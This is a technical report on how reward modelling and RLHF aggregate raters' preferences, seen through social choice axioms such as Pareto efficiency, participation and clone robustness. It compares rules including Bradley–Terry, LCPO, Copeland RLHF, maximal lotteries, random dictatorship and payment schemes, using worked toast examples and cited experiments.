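Participation protects a rater from her own honest ballot, but a rule can have that property and still overrule a clear majority. No rule does everything, so a developer has to decide which failures would do the most harm in a trained model. Besides participation and reinforcement, five properties matter most:

- **Anonymity** means that the result depends on the ballots and not on who cast them. Without it, the model might favour the taste of one supplier's raters. It doesn't guarantee equal influence, since a rater who labels 1,000 pairs still outweighs one who labels ten.
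- **Pareto efficiency** means that if every rater prefers A to B, A ranks above B. A model trained without it may give answers that every rater would have swapped for another.
- **Pairwise majority consistency** means that if the majorities on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the rule outputs that ranking. If it fails, the model may favour an answer that most raters ranked below another.
- **Monotonicity** means that moving a response up on a ballot never hurts that response. If it fails, raters' growing approval of candid answers could make the model less candid.
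- **Independence of clones** means that adding a near-copy of one response doesn't change which kind of response wins. If it fails, the model's style depends on how many similar drafts the developer happened to sample.

These properties apply to scores and rankings, but users interact with a policy. Kim and colleagues restate two of them for policies, including the requirement that if everyone prefers A to B, the policy must produce A at least as often as B. A reward model that ranks A above B doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the starting model produces B ten times as often as A, and the reward model scores A one point higher. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7, so the trained model still produces B 3.7 times as often as A.

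### Overruling a unanimous preference

Pareto efficiency is the property with the strongest case for being required, because no rater gains when a rule violates it. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting violates it when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a response's features. They assume that every rater ranks all the responses and that, for each rater, some set of weights would reproduce her ranking exactly. The model could therefore represent any one rater's ranking, so the failure comes from combining them.

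Their proof uses six responses, and toasts can illustrate it. Suppose the features are humour and warmth, and 100 raters rank all six.

| Toast | Humour | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Sixty raters give humour a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3, so their ranking from best to worst is A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. The other 40 dislike humour and don't care about warmth, so their ranking is C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives humour a weight of about 0.22 and warmth about 0.09, which puts C above C′ even though all 100 raters prefer C′.

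The fit underrates warmth because the rankings don't show how strongly the 60 feel about it. Toasts C and C′ are so alike that comparing them changes the weights too little to correct this. Pairwise majority consistency also fails, because the model could have reproduced the majority order, which is the order of the 60, but didn't.

Changing the loss function doesn't help much, because the theorem covers any loss that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, apart from degenerate cases. That includes the usual alternatives to Bradley–Terry. But the proof relies only on a disagreement over near-identical responses, where the harm is slight. The mistake was larger in the earlier word-count model, which ranked a 100-word toast above a 10-word one that all six raters liked better.

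The restriction to linear rewards also matters less when a model has many features. With 4,096 fixed features, the model can assign any combination of scores to up to 4,097 responses, barring coincidences. For one prompt with nine responses, the fit would therefore match the Borda ranking and respect unanimity. HelpSteer3-Preference contains about 80,000 responses, so the restriction can still limit the scores across a whole data set. Real training adjusts the features as well as the weights, and no study seems to have measured how often a deployed reward model contradicts a unanimous preference.

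### A rule built for limited models

Ge and colleagues propose a replacement, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO). A response's Copeland score is its number of majority wins. LCPO gives first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference. It then fixes that choice and fills each lower place in the same way.

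LCPO satisfies Pareto efficiency, pairwise majority consistency and monotonicity for the winner. It also ranks a response first whenever more than half the raters do. The explicit constraint on unanimous preferences is necessary because, with linear rewards, every rule that uses only the winner of each majority comparison violates Pareto efficiency.

Ranking responses by majority wins gives up reinforcement, the requirement that if two groups of raters produce the same ranking, their merged data should produce it too. In one example, five raters give response A five majority wins and B four, and three other raters give A six and B five. Both groups get the same ranking, with A first. In the merged data, B has six wins and A has five, so B comes first. A developer with two suppliers could therefore get the same ranking from each supplier's data but a different one from both together. Choosing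 the linear ranking with the fewest disagreements, a version of the Kemeny rule, restores reinforcement but violates Pareto efficiency. Adding the unanimity constraint to that rule breaks reinforcement again.

LCPO doesn't satisfy participation either. When the features allow every ranking, it is the same as Copeland's rule, which picks the Condorcet winner when one exists, so Moulin's theorem applies.

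LCPO also cannot always rank a Condorcet winner first, because sometimes no linear reward can. Suppose a compromise toast is a quarter of a unit above average in humour, warmth and brevity. Six specialist toasts each differ from average in only one of these features, by one unit more or less. Three raters each put a different specialist first and the compromise second, so the compromise beats every rival by at least two to one. A linear reward gives the compromise a quarter of the sum of the three feature weights, which is always less than the largest weight in absolute size. One of the specialists scores exactly that largest amount, so the compromise cannot come first.

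*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programmes to find rewards that have a parameter, ε, in addition to the feature weights. Solutions to its first programme satisfy Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency, and solutions to the second also rank the Condorcet winner first. The compromise toast example shows why some extra freedom is necessary. But if a developer has to set ε separately for each rated response, ε offers no guidance on how to score a new one.

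These methods need more data than most projects collect. LCPO requires knowing which response the majority prefers in every pair and which preferences are unanimous, though Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples. With 1,000 responses, it also requires solving on the order of a million small linear programmes.

### A majority of one

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, showing that reward modelling satisfies pairwise majority consistency and picks the Condorcet winner if exactly one rater compares each pair of responses. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice.

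The reasoning is short. With one comparison per pair, the data are balanced, so fitted scores follow Borda scores. A response's Borda score is then just the number of comparisons it won, which is also its Copeland score. A response that won every comparison therefore comes first. (As before, a small penalty keeps its score finite.)

But a single rater judges each pair, so the "majority" in this theorem is that one rater's answer. Suppose 60% of a population prefers A to each of three other responses, and a different random rater judges each pair. A wins all three of its comparisons only 21.6% of the time. If one consistent rater judges every pair, the winner is that rater's favourite. The theorem shows only that the fit respects the recorded answers, which may differ from what most people want.

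The assumption matches InstructGPT's procedure within a prompt, where one contractor ranked the responses, but not HelpSteer3-Preference's, where several people judged each pair. It almost always fails across prompts, because raters never compare most pairs. The theorem doesn't contradict the result on linear rewards, because it applies when every response can have its own score. Under the same assumption, reward modelling still violates Pareto efficiency, but only because a rater may give circular answers, which no ranking can match.

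Xiao and colleagues call the favourable result "largely incidental", a side effect of the cost of hiring a second rater. For projects with several raters per pair, they propose Copeland RLHF, in which the developer takes a majority vote on each pair and trains on the result as a single comparison. With complete rankings and free scores, this method satisfies Pareto efficiency and selects the Condorcet winner when one exists. The participation guarantee for summed losses does not apply to it, because the loss is no longer a sum of separate terms for each rater.

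### Adding a copy of a toast

Near-duplicates are common in preference data because developers often sample several responses from the same model. In the 23-rater example, C won the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. If we add C′, a toast so similar to C that raters can't tell them apart, and count each rater's comparison of the two as half a win for each, B rises to 37 points, while C and C′ get 36.5 each and A gets 28. Adding a copy of the winning toast makes it lose because 13 of the 23 raters prefer B to C, so the copy gives B 13 more points but C only 11.5.

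Copies can also help a response under Borda count. If 60 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, A wins. But if a slightly worse version of B is added and everyone ranks it just below B, B beats A by 140 points to 120. Anyone who controls which responses raters see could use this deliberately.

Adding copies of an option can also change the winner under majority-based rules. The three toasts tie under Copeland's rule with one majority win each, but adding C′ gives B a second win and puts it first. Adding three copies of A changes the Kemeny winner from B to C. A restricted reward model has the same problem. In the six-rater word-count example, adding a copy of the 10-word toast would move the 10-word toasts back to the top.

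In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a rule robust if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes any score, provided the data reflect the population's true win rates. They prove that standard fitting with a penalty is not robust in this sense. They instead weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response, and weight each pair in the loss by the product of its two responses' weights. A new copy then takes its weight mostly from the original. If C and C′ share C's old weight equally, the toasts return to the order C, B, A.

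The weighted method also satisfies participation when every rater ranks all the responses, although Procaccia and colleagues don't discuss abstention. Its scores follow weighted win rates, so each ballot gives a response the combined weight of everything ranked below it, plus half its own weight. These points fall with every step down the ballot, so the argument for Borda applies. A developer can therefore use this method to both protect raters and discount copies.

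The practical evidence for the method is limited to one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-copies, the topic that the standard reward model scored highest changed from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores hardly changed. The researchers caution that this doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems. The method also assumes that similar texts are about equally good, but the software that measures similarity may rate two answers as almost identical when one recommends 5 mg of a drug and the other 50 mg.

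### Following the majority or protecting the rater

Discounting copies doesn't resolve the conflict between participation and Condorcet consistency, the property of always picking the Condorcet winner. Suppose three raters report ABC and two report BCA. A is the first choice of most raters, so it beats both rivals by three to two and is the Condorcet winner. But B wins the Borda count by seven points to six, so a Bradley–Terry fit also puts B first.

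If a developer then showed only A and B to the same five people, most would prefer A. This is a good argument for Condorcet consistency, since public leaderboards also compare models head to head. B also won only because the developer chose to sample C. Without C, A would win by three to two.

On the other hand, two raters rank A last and none ranks B last, so B may be the better compromise where people's values differ. Borda also lets the developer promise each rater that an honest, complete ballot won't give her a worse winner than abstaining would. That promise matters most when the raters are volunteers or members of the public, because it would be awkward to invite people to have a say when some of them would do better to stay silent.

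The conflict between Condorcet consistency and participation may not arise when there are few responses or raters. With two responses, simple majority voting satisfies both properties. With three, maximin with a fixed tie-break satisfies both, but Copeland's rule doesn't. Suppose two raters rank the responses CAB (C first, B last), two rank them BCA and one ranks them ABC. Each response has one majority win, and an alphabetical tie-break picks A. If one of the BCA raters leaves, C beats A, ties with B and wins outright, so that rater gets her second choice instead of her last. With four responses, the look-up table from the SAT solver satisfies both properties for up to 11 raters, and maximal lotteries satisfy both for any number of raters.

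A reward model can bring the conflict back even if no rater sees more than two responses, because the trained policy chooses among all the toasts it could write, using scores that reflect thousands of raters. Even if the developer could perfectly predict every rater's full ranking of those toasts, a reward that always put the majority's choice on top would, in some profile, leave some honest rater worse off than if they had abstained. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real, sparse data, and nobody seems to have proved a version that does.

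Sparse data also weaken the participation argument for keeping standard training (Borda), because missing comparisons already undo the guarantee that taking part won't leave a rater worse off. Choosing better questions would probably help raters more than switching from Borda to a majority rule. The choice between the two rules starts to matter when a jury ranks every response.

### How far voting theorems carry over

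Dai and Fleisig object that established voting results don't directly apply to RLHF, because it differs so much from an election. They argue that some properties have no clear equivalent in RLHF, such as the requirement that a response ranked first by most voters must win, since training doesn't aim to pick a single winner. They rewrite other properties to cover unseen responses and raters.

Their translation of Condorcet consistency changes the property substantially. It requires A to score above B when raters' *average* strength of preference for A over B exceeds some threshold. In the earlier example about humour, the average favours the funnier response, although 60% of raters prefer the serious one. A rule that adds up the raters' true rewards satisfies this version, and it also satisfies participation because it is additive. This removes the conflict between the two properties, but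 only if the developer knows how strongly each rater feels, and pairwise choices reveal that poorly.

The objection has more force against guarantees than against counterexamples. Borda's participation guarantee, for example, no longer holds when comparisons are missing. But a failure found with complete ballots is still a failure of the training method, as Ge and colleagues point out about their own negative results, although real data may never resemble the counterexample. Wojtowicz and colleagues also narrow the gap between social choice theory and alignment by proving that alignment is a case of linear social choice whenever a linear function can represent people's utilities.

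### Comparing the rules

The table covers the case where every rater ranks all the responses. All seven rules satisfy anonymity in this case. "Free scores" means that each response has its own adjustable score, and participation refers to the top response. As before, a rule gets a "no" if it fails on even one profile.

Answers marked with an asterisk follow from arguments and examples earlier in this report. The unmarked answers for free scores come from Noothigattu and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Procaccia and colleagues. The unmarked answers for linear rewards, and Copeland's failure of reinforcement, come from Ge and colleagues. The last row relies on *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*.

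| Rule | Pareto | Pairwise majority | Condorcet winner | Monotonicity | Reinforcement | Clones | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, free scores | yes | no | no | yes | yes* | no | yes* |
| Bradley–Terry, linear rewards | no | no | no* | unknown | unknown | no* | no* |
| Clone-weighted fit, free scores | yes* | no* | no* | yes* | yes* | yes | yes* |
| Copeland RLHF, free scores | yes | yes | yes | yes* | no | no* | no* |
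| LCPO, linear rewards | yes | yes | no* | yes | no | no* | no* |
| Kemeny, linear rewards | no | yes | no* | yes* | yes | no* | no* |
| Second linear programme, with ε | yes | yes | yes | unknown | unknown | unknown | no* |

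## Which designs make taking part worthwhile, and what do they cost?

A rule can satisfy the participation criterion without giving anyone a reason to take part, since one ballot among thousands seldom changes the result. Leaving part of the result to chance can give raters more reason to take part, because a single ballot can always shift a probability slightly. Developers can also pay raters, or accept that some questions won't get a collective answer.

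### Drawing one rater at random

Random dictatorship draws one rater at random and uses her favourite response. When a new rater joins n others, the draw picks her with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise it works as it did before. If her favourite used to win with probability p, it now wins with probability

$$\frac{np+1}{n+1} \;=\; p + \frac{1-p}{n+1}$$

Every other response loses a fraction 1/(n + 1) of its old probability. All of that goes to her favourite, so she cannot lose, and she gains unless her favourite was already certain to win. If a rater with the order ABC joins the 23 in the toast example, the probabilities change as follows:

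| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 raters | 34.8% | 39.1% | 26.1% |
| After she joins | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice*, call this very strong participation. If raters can report ties, the rule draws a second rater to choose among the first one's favourites, then a third, and so on. A single rater still never loses by joining, but two who join together can. Suppose four raters report (AD)BC, (BC)AD, (AC)BD and (BD)AC, with brackets around ties. A and B each win with probability 1/3, and C and D each win with probability 1/6. If the first two raters leave, A and B each win with probability 1/2. The two who left have the same chance of getting a favourite as before and no longer risk getting their last choice.

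Random dictatorship also rewards honesty. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) restates Gibbard's 1977 theorem that no other anonymous lottery rule is strategyproof for all utilities that fit a rater's ranking, if every response must be certain to win for some combination of rankings. The lottery rule in *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017) also has very strong participation, but raters can gain by submitting false ballots.

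A drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores compromises. If half the raters love the jokes and hate the formal toast, and the other half feel the reverse, the plain toast never wins, even if everyone finds it nearly as good as their favourite. The rule also gives every rater a share of the output, however extreme her views. If one rater in 1,000 favours a dangerous answer, users get it on average once in every 1,000 draws unless the developer removes such answers first.

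The rule also needs data that pairwise comparisons can't supply. Every comparison is a tie whether raters split evenly between ABC and CBA or between BAC and CAB, but B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the raters in the second.

### Replacing the draw with one model

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping track of who gave each answer and estimating each rater's preferences separately, as Pessimistic Median of MLEs does. They assume that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. After deployment, the model faces choices between two responses whose features differ by a vector α, and it picks the first with probability σ(α·θ), where θ is the model's own set of weights. Its impact is the average change in features compared with tossing a coin:

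$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,(\sigma(\alpha\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12)\big]$$

A rater with weights θᵢ gets welfare θᵢ·ψ(θ) from a model with weights θ and impact ψ(θ), so two models with the same impact are equally good for her. The expected impact of random dictatorship is the average of the raters' ideal impacts. The set of achievable impacts is convex, so it contains this average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of model weights produces the average exactly unless it lies on the set's boundary, as it does if all the raters want the same thing. On the boundary, one model can get as close to the average as the developer likes.

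The single model matches random dictatorship only on average. Suppose seven of ten raters want warmer toasts, and the two toasts in each choice differ by one unit of warmth half the time and by three units the other half. Random dictatorship picks the warmer toast 70% of the time in both cases. The single model with the same impact picks it about 59% of the time when the gap is one unit and 74% when it is three.

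The participation guarantee also holds here, because when a rater joins n others, the target moves a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the way towards her ideal impact, which is at least as good for her as any achievable impact. This assumes that the developer estimates her weights correctly and knows which choices the model will face.

Random dictatorship is one case of what Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues. Each deployment choice goes to a separate vote. Each rater's estimated weights determine which response she supports, and extra support for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen. They prove that all such rules are strategyproof, because a rater who exaggerates a preference still supports the same response. A simple majority vote on each choice also satisfies participation, though a rule with a quorum might not. These results are possible because every choice has only two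 options, whereas a language model writing a toast has vastly more.

Standard training comes close to this family. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if the training questions have the same mix as the deployment choices, the fitted model has the same impact as putting each question to a randomly chosen labeler. But real labelers are inconsistent, so an honest one can end up worse off by taking part. Suppose nine raters pick the warmer toast 95% of the time, and a tenth, who also prefers warmth, picks it 73% of the time. If she joins, the model's chance of choosing the warmer toast falls on average from 95% to about 93%.

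### Limits on how much anyone is harmed

Random dictatorship can produce very low total welfare. Suppose nine raters each prefer A by one unit and a tenth prefers B by ten units. B gives higher total welfare, but the rule picks A 90% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

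An alternative design maximises total welfare while keeping every rater at or above a floor. With a floor of zero, no rater does worse than she would under a model that picks at random. The solution works like a weighted sum that gives extra weight to raters who would otherwise fall below their floors.

The participation argument for additive rules also applies to these floors if everyone else's floor stays fixed when a rater joins. If the model trained without her already meets her floor, the developer can still choose it, and would switch only to a model that is at least as good for her. If that model doesn't meet her floor, joining raises her welfare to at least that level. The argument fails when floors depend on who takes part, as they do if each rater's floor is her welfare under random dictatorship, which Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest. Floors also don't stop raters from overstating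 their preferences.

The experiments used people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, language-model responses, and the Moral Machine project's trolley problems. Wojtowicz and colleagues described the options by 5 to 20 features, estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature, and calculated the participant's welfare under each method. The data on language-model responses came from 2,387 annotators.

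For those responses, standard training, random dictatorship and even maximising total welfare each left some annotators worse off than random choice would have. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of annotators accounted for most of that drop, and including them considerably reduced welfare for everyone else.

People disagreed about which direction was better in the trolley problems and the language-model responses, while in the kidney and food data they mostly differed in how strongly they felt. Random dictatorship did not reach the best total welfare, but it avoided the extreme losses that the theory allows. It also spread welfare most evenly when choices were close to deterministic. These results depend on the linear model of preferences, since nobody asked the participants how they liked the resulting decisions.

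### Maximal lotteries and the question of what counts as worse

A maximal lottery responds to majorities and uses only pairwise comparisons. Its participation guarantee covers only whether the lottery with a rater's vote or the one without it is more likely to give her the better response, not how much better that response is. Taking part can therefore still lower her expected utility.

In the toast example with 23 raters, the maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. If a rater who ranks them ABC joins, the probabilities become 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so both her favourite and her last choice become more likely. If one toast is drawn from each lottery, each lottery has a 19/66 chance of giving her the better one, so by this standard joining leaves her no worse off. But if A is worth 1 to her, B 0.9 and C nothing, joining lowers her expected utility from about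 0.85 to 0.78. With C worth nothing, her expected utility falls whenever B is worth more than 4/9 as much as A.

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer left open whether any lottery rule that always picks the Condorcet winner could rule out such losses. Brandt and colleagues used the same computer methods as for Moulin's theorem to show that none can when there are four or more responses and at least 12 raters. A rule that draws at random among the Borda winners does rule out these losses, because it doesn't have to pick the Condorcet winner.

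| What joining guarantees an honest rater | Random dictatorship | Random Borda winner | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining is not better for all utilities that fit her ranking | yes | yes | yes |
| She is at least as likely to get the better response | yes | yes | yes |
| Her expected utility never falls | yes | yes | no |
| It rises unless her favourite was already certain | yes | no | no |

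Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery. It sets up a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that a randomly chosen person would prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, neither policy can improve its chance of being preferred by changing how often it gives each response. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random. In practice, developers must estimate the share of people who prefer one response to another, and they usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

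Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by asking it to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons for each simulated group of raters, then trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method from the Nash family.

| Simulated raters | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
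| The same five, with green removed | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| Three whose majorities form a cycle | one colour, in this run green | each colour about a third of the time |

In the first group, three of the five raters like blue best, but red has the higher Borda score. The results match the theory closely, but the raters were simulated and chose among three one-word answers. None of the tests involved removing a rater to see how the output changed.

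A maximal lottery also offers little to a minority. If 51% of raters put A first, A wins every time. Unlike maximal lotteries, *Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* guarantees each of n raters at least 1/n of the highest expected utility she could get.

### Estimating each group's share

The method proposed by Kim and colleagues tries to give each response about as much probability as the share of raters who rank it first. Pairwise data don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. If 8 of 23 raters prefer A to C, at most 8 can have A as their favourite. The upper bound for a response is therefore its lowest share of support in any comparison:

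$$u_i = \min_{j\neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the toast example, the bounds are 8/23 for A, 11/23 for B and 10/23 for C. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 27.6% for A, 37.9% for B and 34.5% for C. The true shares of first places are 34.8%, 39.1% and 26.1%, so A's supporters get about 79% of their proportional share of the probability.

The method also limits how much a group can gain by lying. If a share w of raters have the same favourite, they cannot use false ballots to raise its probability above u/(u + 1 − w), which is at most (1 + w)/2. The nine BCA raters therefore could not push B above 44%, and no mix of BCA and BAC ballots would raise B's probability at all. Under Borda, two of these nine raters could make B the outright winner by reporting BAC.

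Kim and colleagues give proofs for four axioms, but participation is not one of them, and an honest rater can lose expected utility by joining. Suppose five raters report ACB, two ABC and three CBA. The policy gives A 58.3%, B 16.7% and C 25%. If an eleventh rater joins and reports ABC, A falls to 57.1%, B rises to 21.4% and C falls to 21.4%. Her ballot adds one vote to A's weakest comparison and one to B's, which is a larger proportional increase for B. If C is worth nothing to her, she loses expected utility when B is worth less than a quarter as much as A.

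Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They measured how often people preferred the policy's output to a baseline's, and scored proportionality by the response that did worst relative to its share of first choices. A score of 1 means that every response got at least its full share. A parameter, β, moves the method from proportional shares (β = 0) towards always picking one winner. These are the language-model results for β = 0 and for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

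| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional | Proportionality, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Level of expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.501 | 0.379 |

The colour test had 1,000 simulated evaluators and ten colours. Even with the proportional method, at least one colour appeared only about 9% as often as its number of supporters would justify, and the win rate dropped by 24 points. The losses in the other two tests were small, but the gain for expertise was also small. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons in those tests and classified the model's answers, which added noise. In the film test, a group gained an average of 0.061 in probability by manipulating standard RLHF, but less than 0.001 by manipulating the new method at β = 1.

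### Paying people to join or to skip

If an organisation would lose by taking part, a developer can compensate it with money or charge those who gain. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the provider maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by claiming to value its least favourite response even less than it does.

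One design extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, in which each participant pays for the loss its participation causes the others. Suppose one department would pay $30,000 more for a friendly model than for a formal one, while two others would pay $20,000 and $5,000 more for the formal one. The friendly model wins by $30,000 to $25,000. The first department pays the $25,000 that the others lose, which leaves it $5,000 better off than if it had stayed away and the formal model had won. The other two pay nothing because neither changes the result.

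Sun and colleagues also define individual rationality, which requires that an honest group's benefit from the model be at least as large as its payment. This compares joining with getting nothing, which is right if groups that don't join can't use the model. A group that could use it anyway would compare joining with using the model trained without its input. The standard VCG payment passes this stricter test, as the first department's case shows. But if the provider also charged every department $10,000 towards training, the first would do better to stay out and use the formal model for free. Soumalias and colleagues (2024) also use payments to make honest reports the best strategy, in their case for advertisers who want to influence a language model's replies.

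These schemes suit organisations that buy a service together. They would be hard to justify in a public consultation, where they would give more influence to people with more money.

Payments can also encourage hired raters to skip questions when they are unsure. In a rule designed by Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou, some questions have known answers, but the rater doesn't know which. Her bonus starts at a small amount. For each question with a known answer, the bonus is multiplied by 1/T if she gets it right, stays the same if she skips it, and drops to zero if she gets it wrong. If she thinks she is right with probability p, she expects answering to multiply her bonus by p/T, so she should answer only if p is above T. With T = 0.9, the poorly informed rater in the medicine example, who was right two times in three, would skip.

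The developer chooses the threshold, but a low one can be expensive. At T = 0.5, the bonus doubles with each correct answer, so one cent can grow to $10.24 over ten questions with known answers. The rule also works only for questions that have a right answer, and a choice between two wedding toasts doesn't have one.

### Leaving disagreements open

Selective aggregation, proposed in 2025, ranks one response above another only when enough raters agree, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. In a simple version with a 60% threshold, the toast example yields only the ranking of C over A, with 65% support. B narrowly loses to A and narrowly beats C, so both of those pairs stay unranked.

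On a single pair, joining can't hurt an honest rater. Her vote for A raises A's share, so it can't remove a verdict for A or create one for B. Across several pairs the guarantee is weaker, because a verdict she helps create for B over C could lift B above A in a reward model trained on the results. Verdicts can also contradict one another. In the four-rater Kemeny example, 75% majorities form a cycle, so even a 70% threshold would leave the developer without a consistent ranking.

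The deployed model still has to answer the prompt. If the developer drops the contested comparisons, the reward model scores those responses using what it learned from other comparisons, and its scores may favour one side without any vote. When there is no verdict, the developer could instead have the model offer several answers or ask the user what she wants.

### Comparing the bills

The designs differ most in what the developer has to know about each rater.

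| Design | Cost in welfare | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | ignores compromises and strength of feeling | each rater's favourite, or a model of her preferences |
| Welfare floors | lowers average welfare to protect a few | how strongly each rater feels |
| Maximal lottery | a narrow majority can take everything | support for each response in every pair |
| Proportional method | fewer people prefer the output | support for each response in every pair |
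| VCG payments | wealthier groups have more influence | each group's values in money |
| Bonuses for skipping | none directly, but raters' opinions on matters of taste go unrewarded | questions with known answers |
| Selective aggregation | no guidance on contested questions | several raters for each pair |

Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at roughly a dollar. At that price, each colour test by Maura-Rivero and colleagues would cost about $2,000, because it used 2,048 comparisons for only three possible answers. The film test would cost $100,000, because it used 100,000 comparisons for 20 films, or about 526 per pair. Estimating each rater's preferences separately is also expensive. If each of 1,000 raters had to compare 50 pairs to show how much weight she gives to 15 features, the labels would cost $50,000, and each rater would judge more pairs than the average HelpSteer3-Preference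 annotator did.

The designs differ less in how much compute they need for training. Kim and colleagues report that their method uses about as much compute as standard RLHF and more than direct preference optimisation. Once the developer has estimated everyone's preferences, random dictatorship needs only one deployed model, rather than one for each rater. A jury that ranks a handful of responses in full needs none of these designs to protect honest raters, because a Borda count already protects them.
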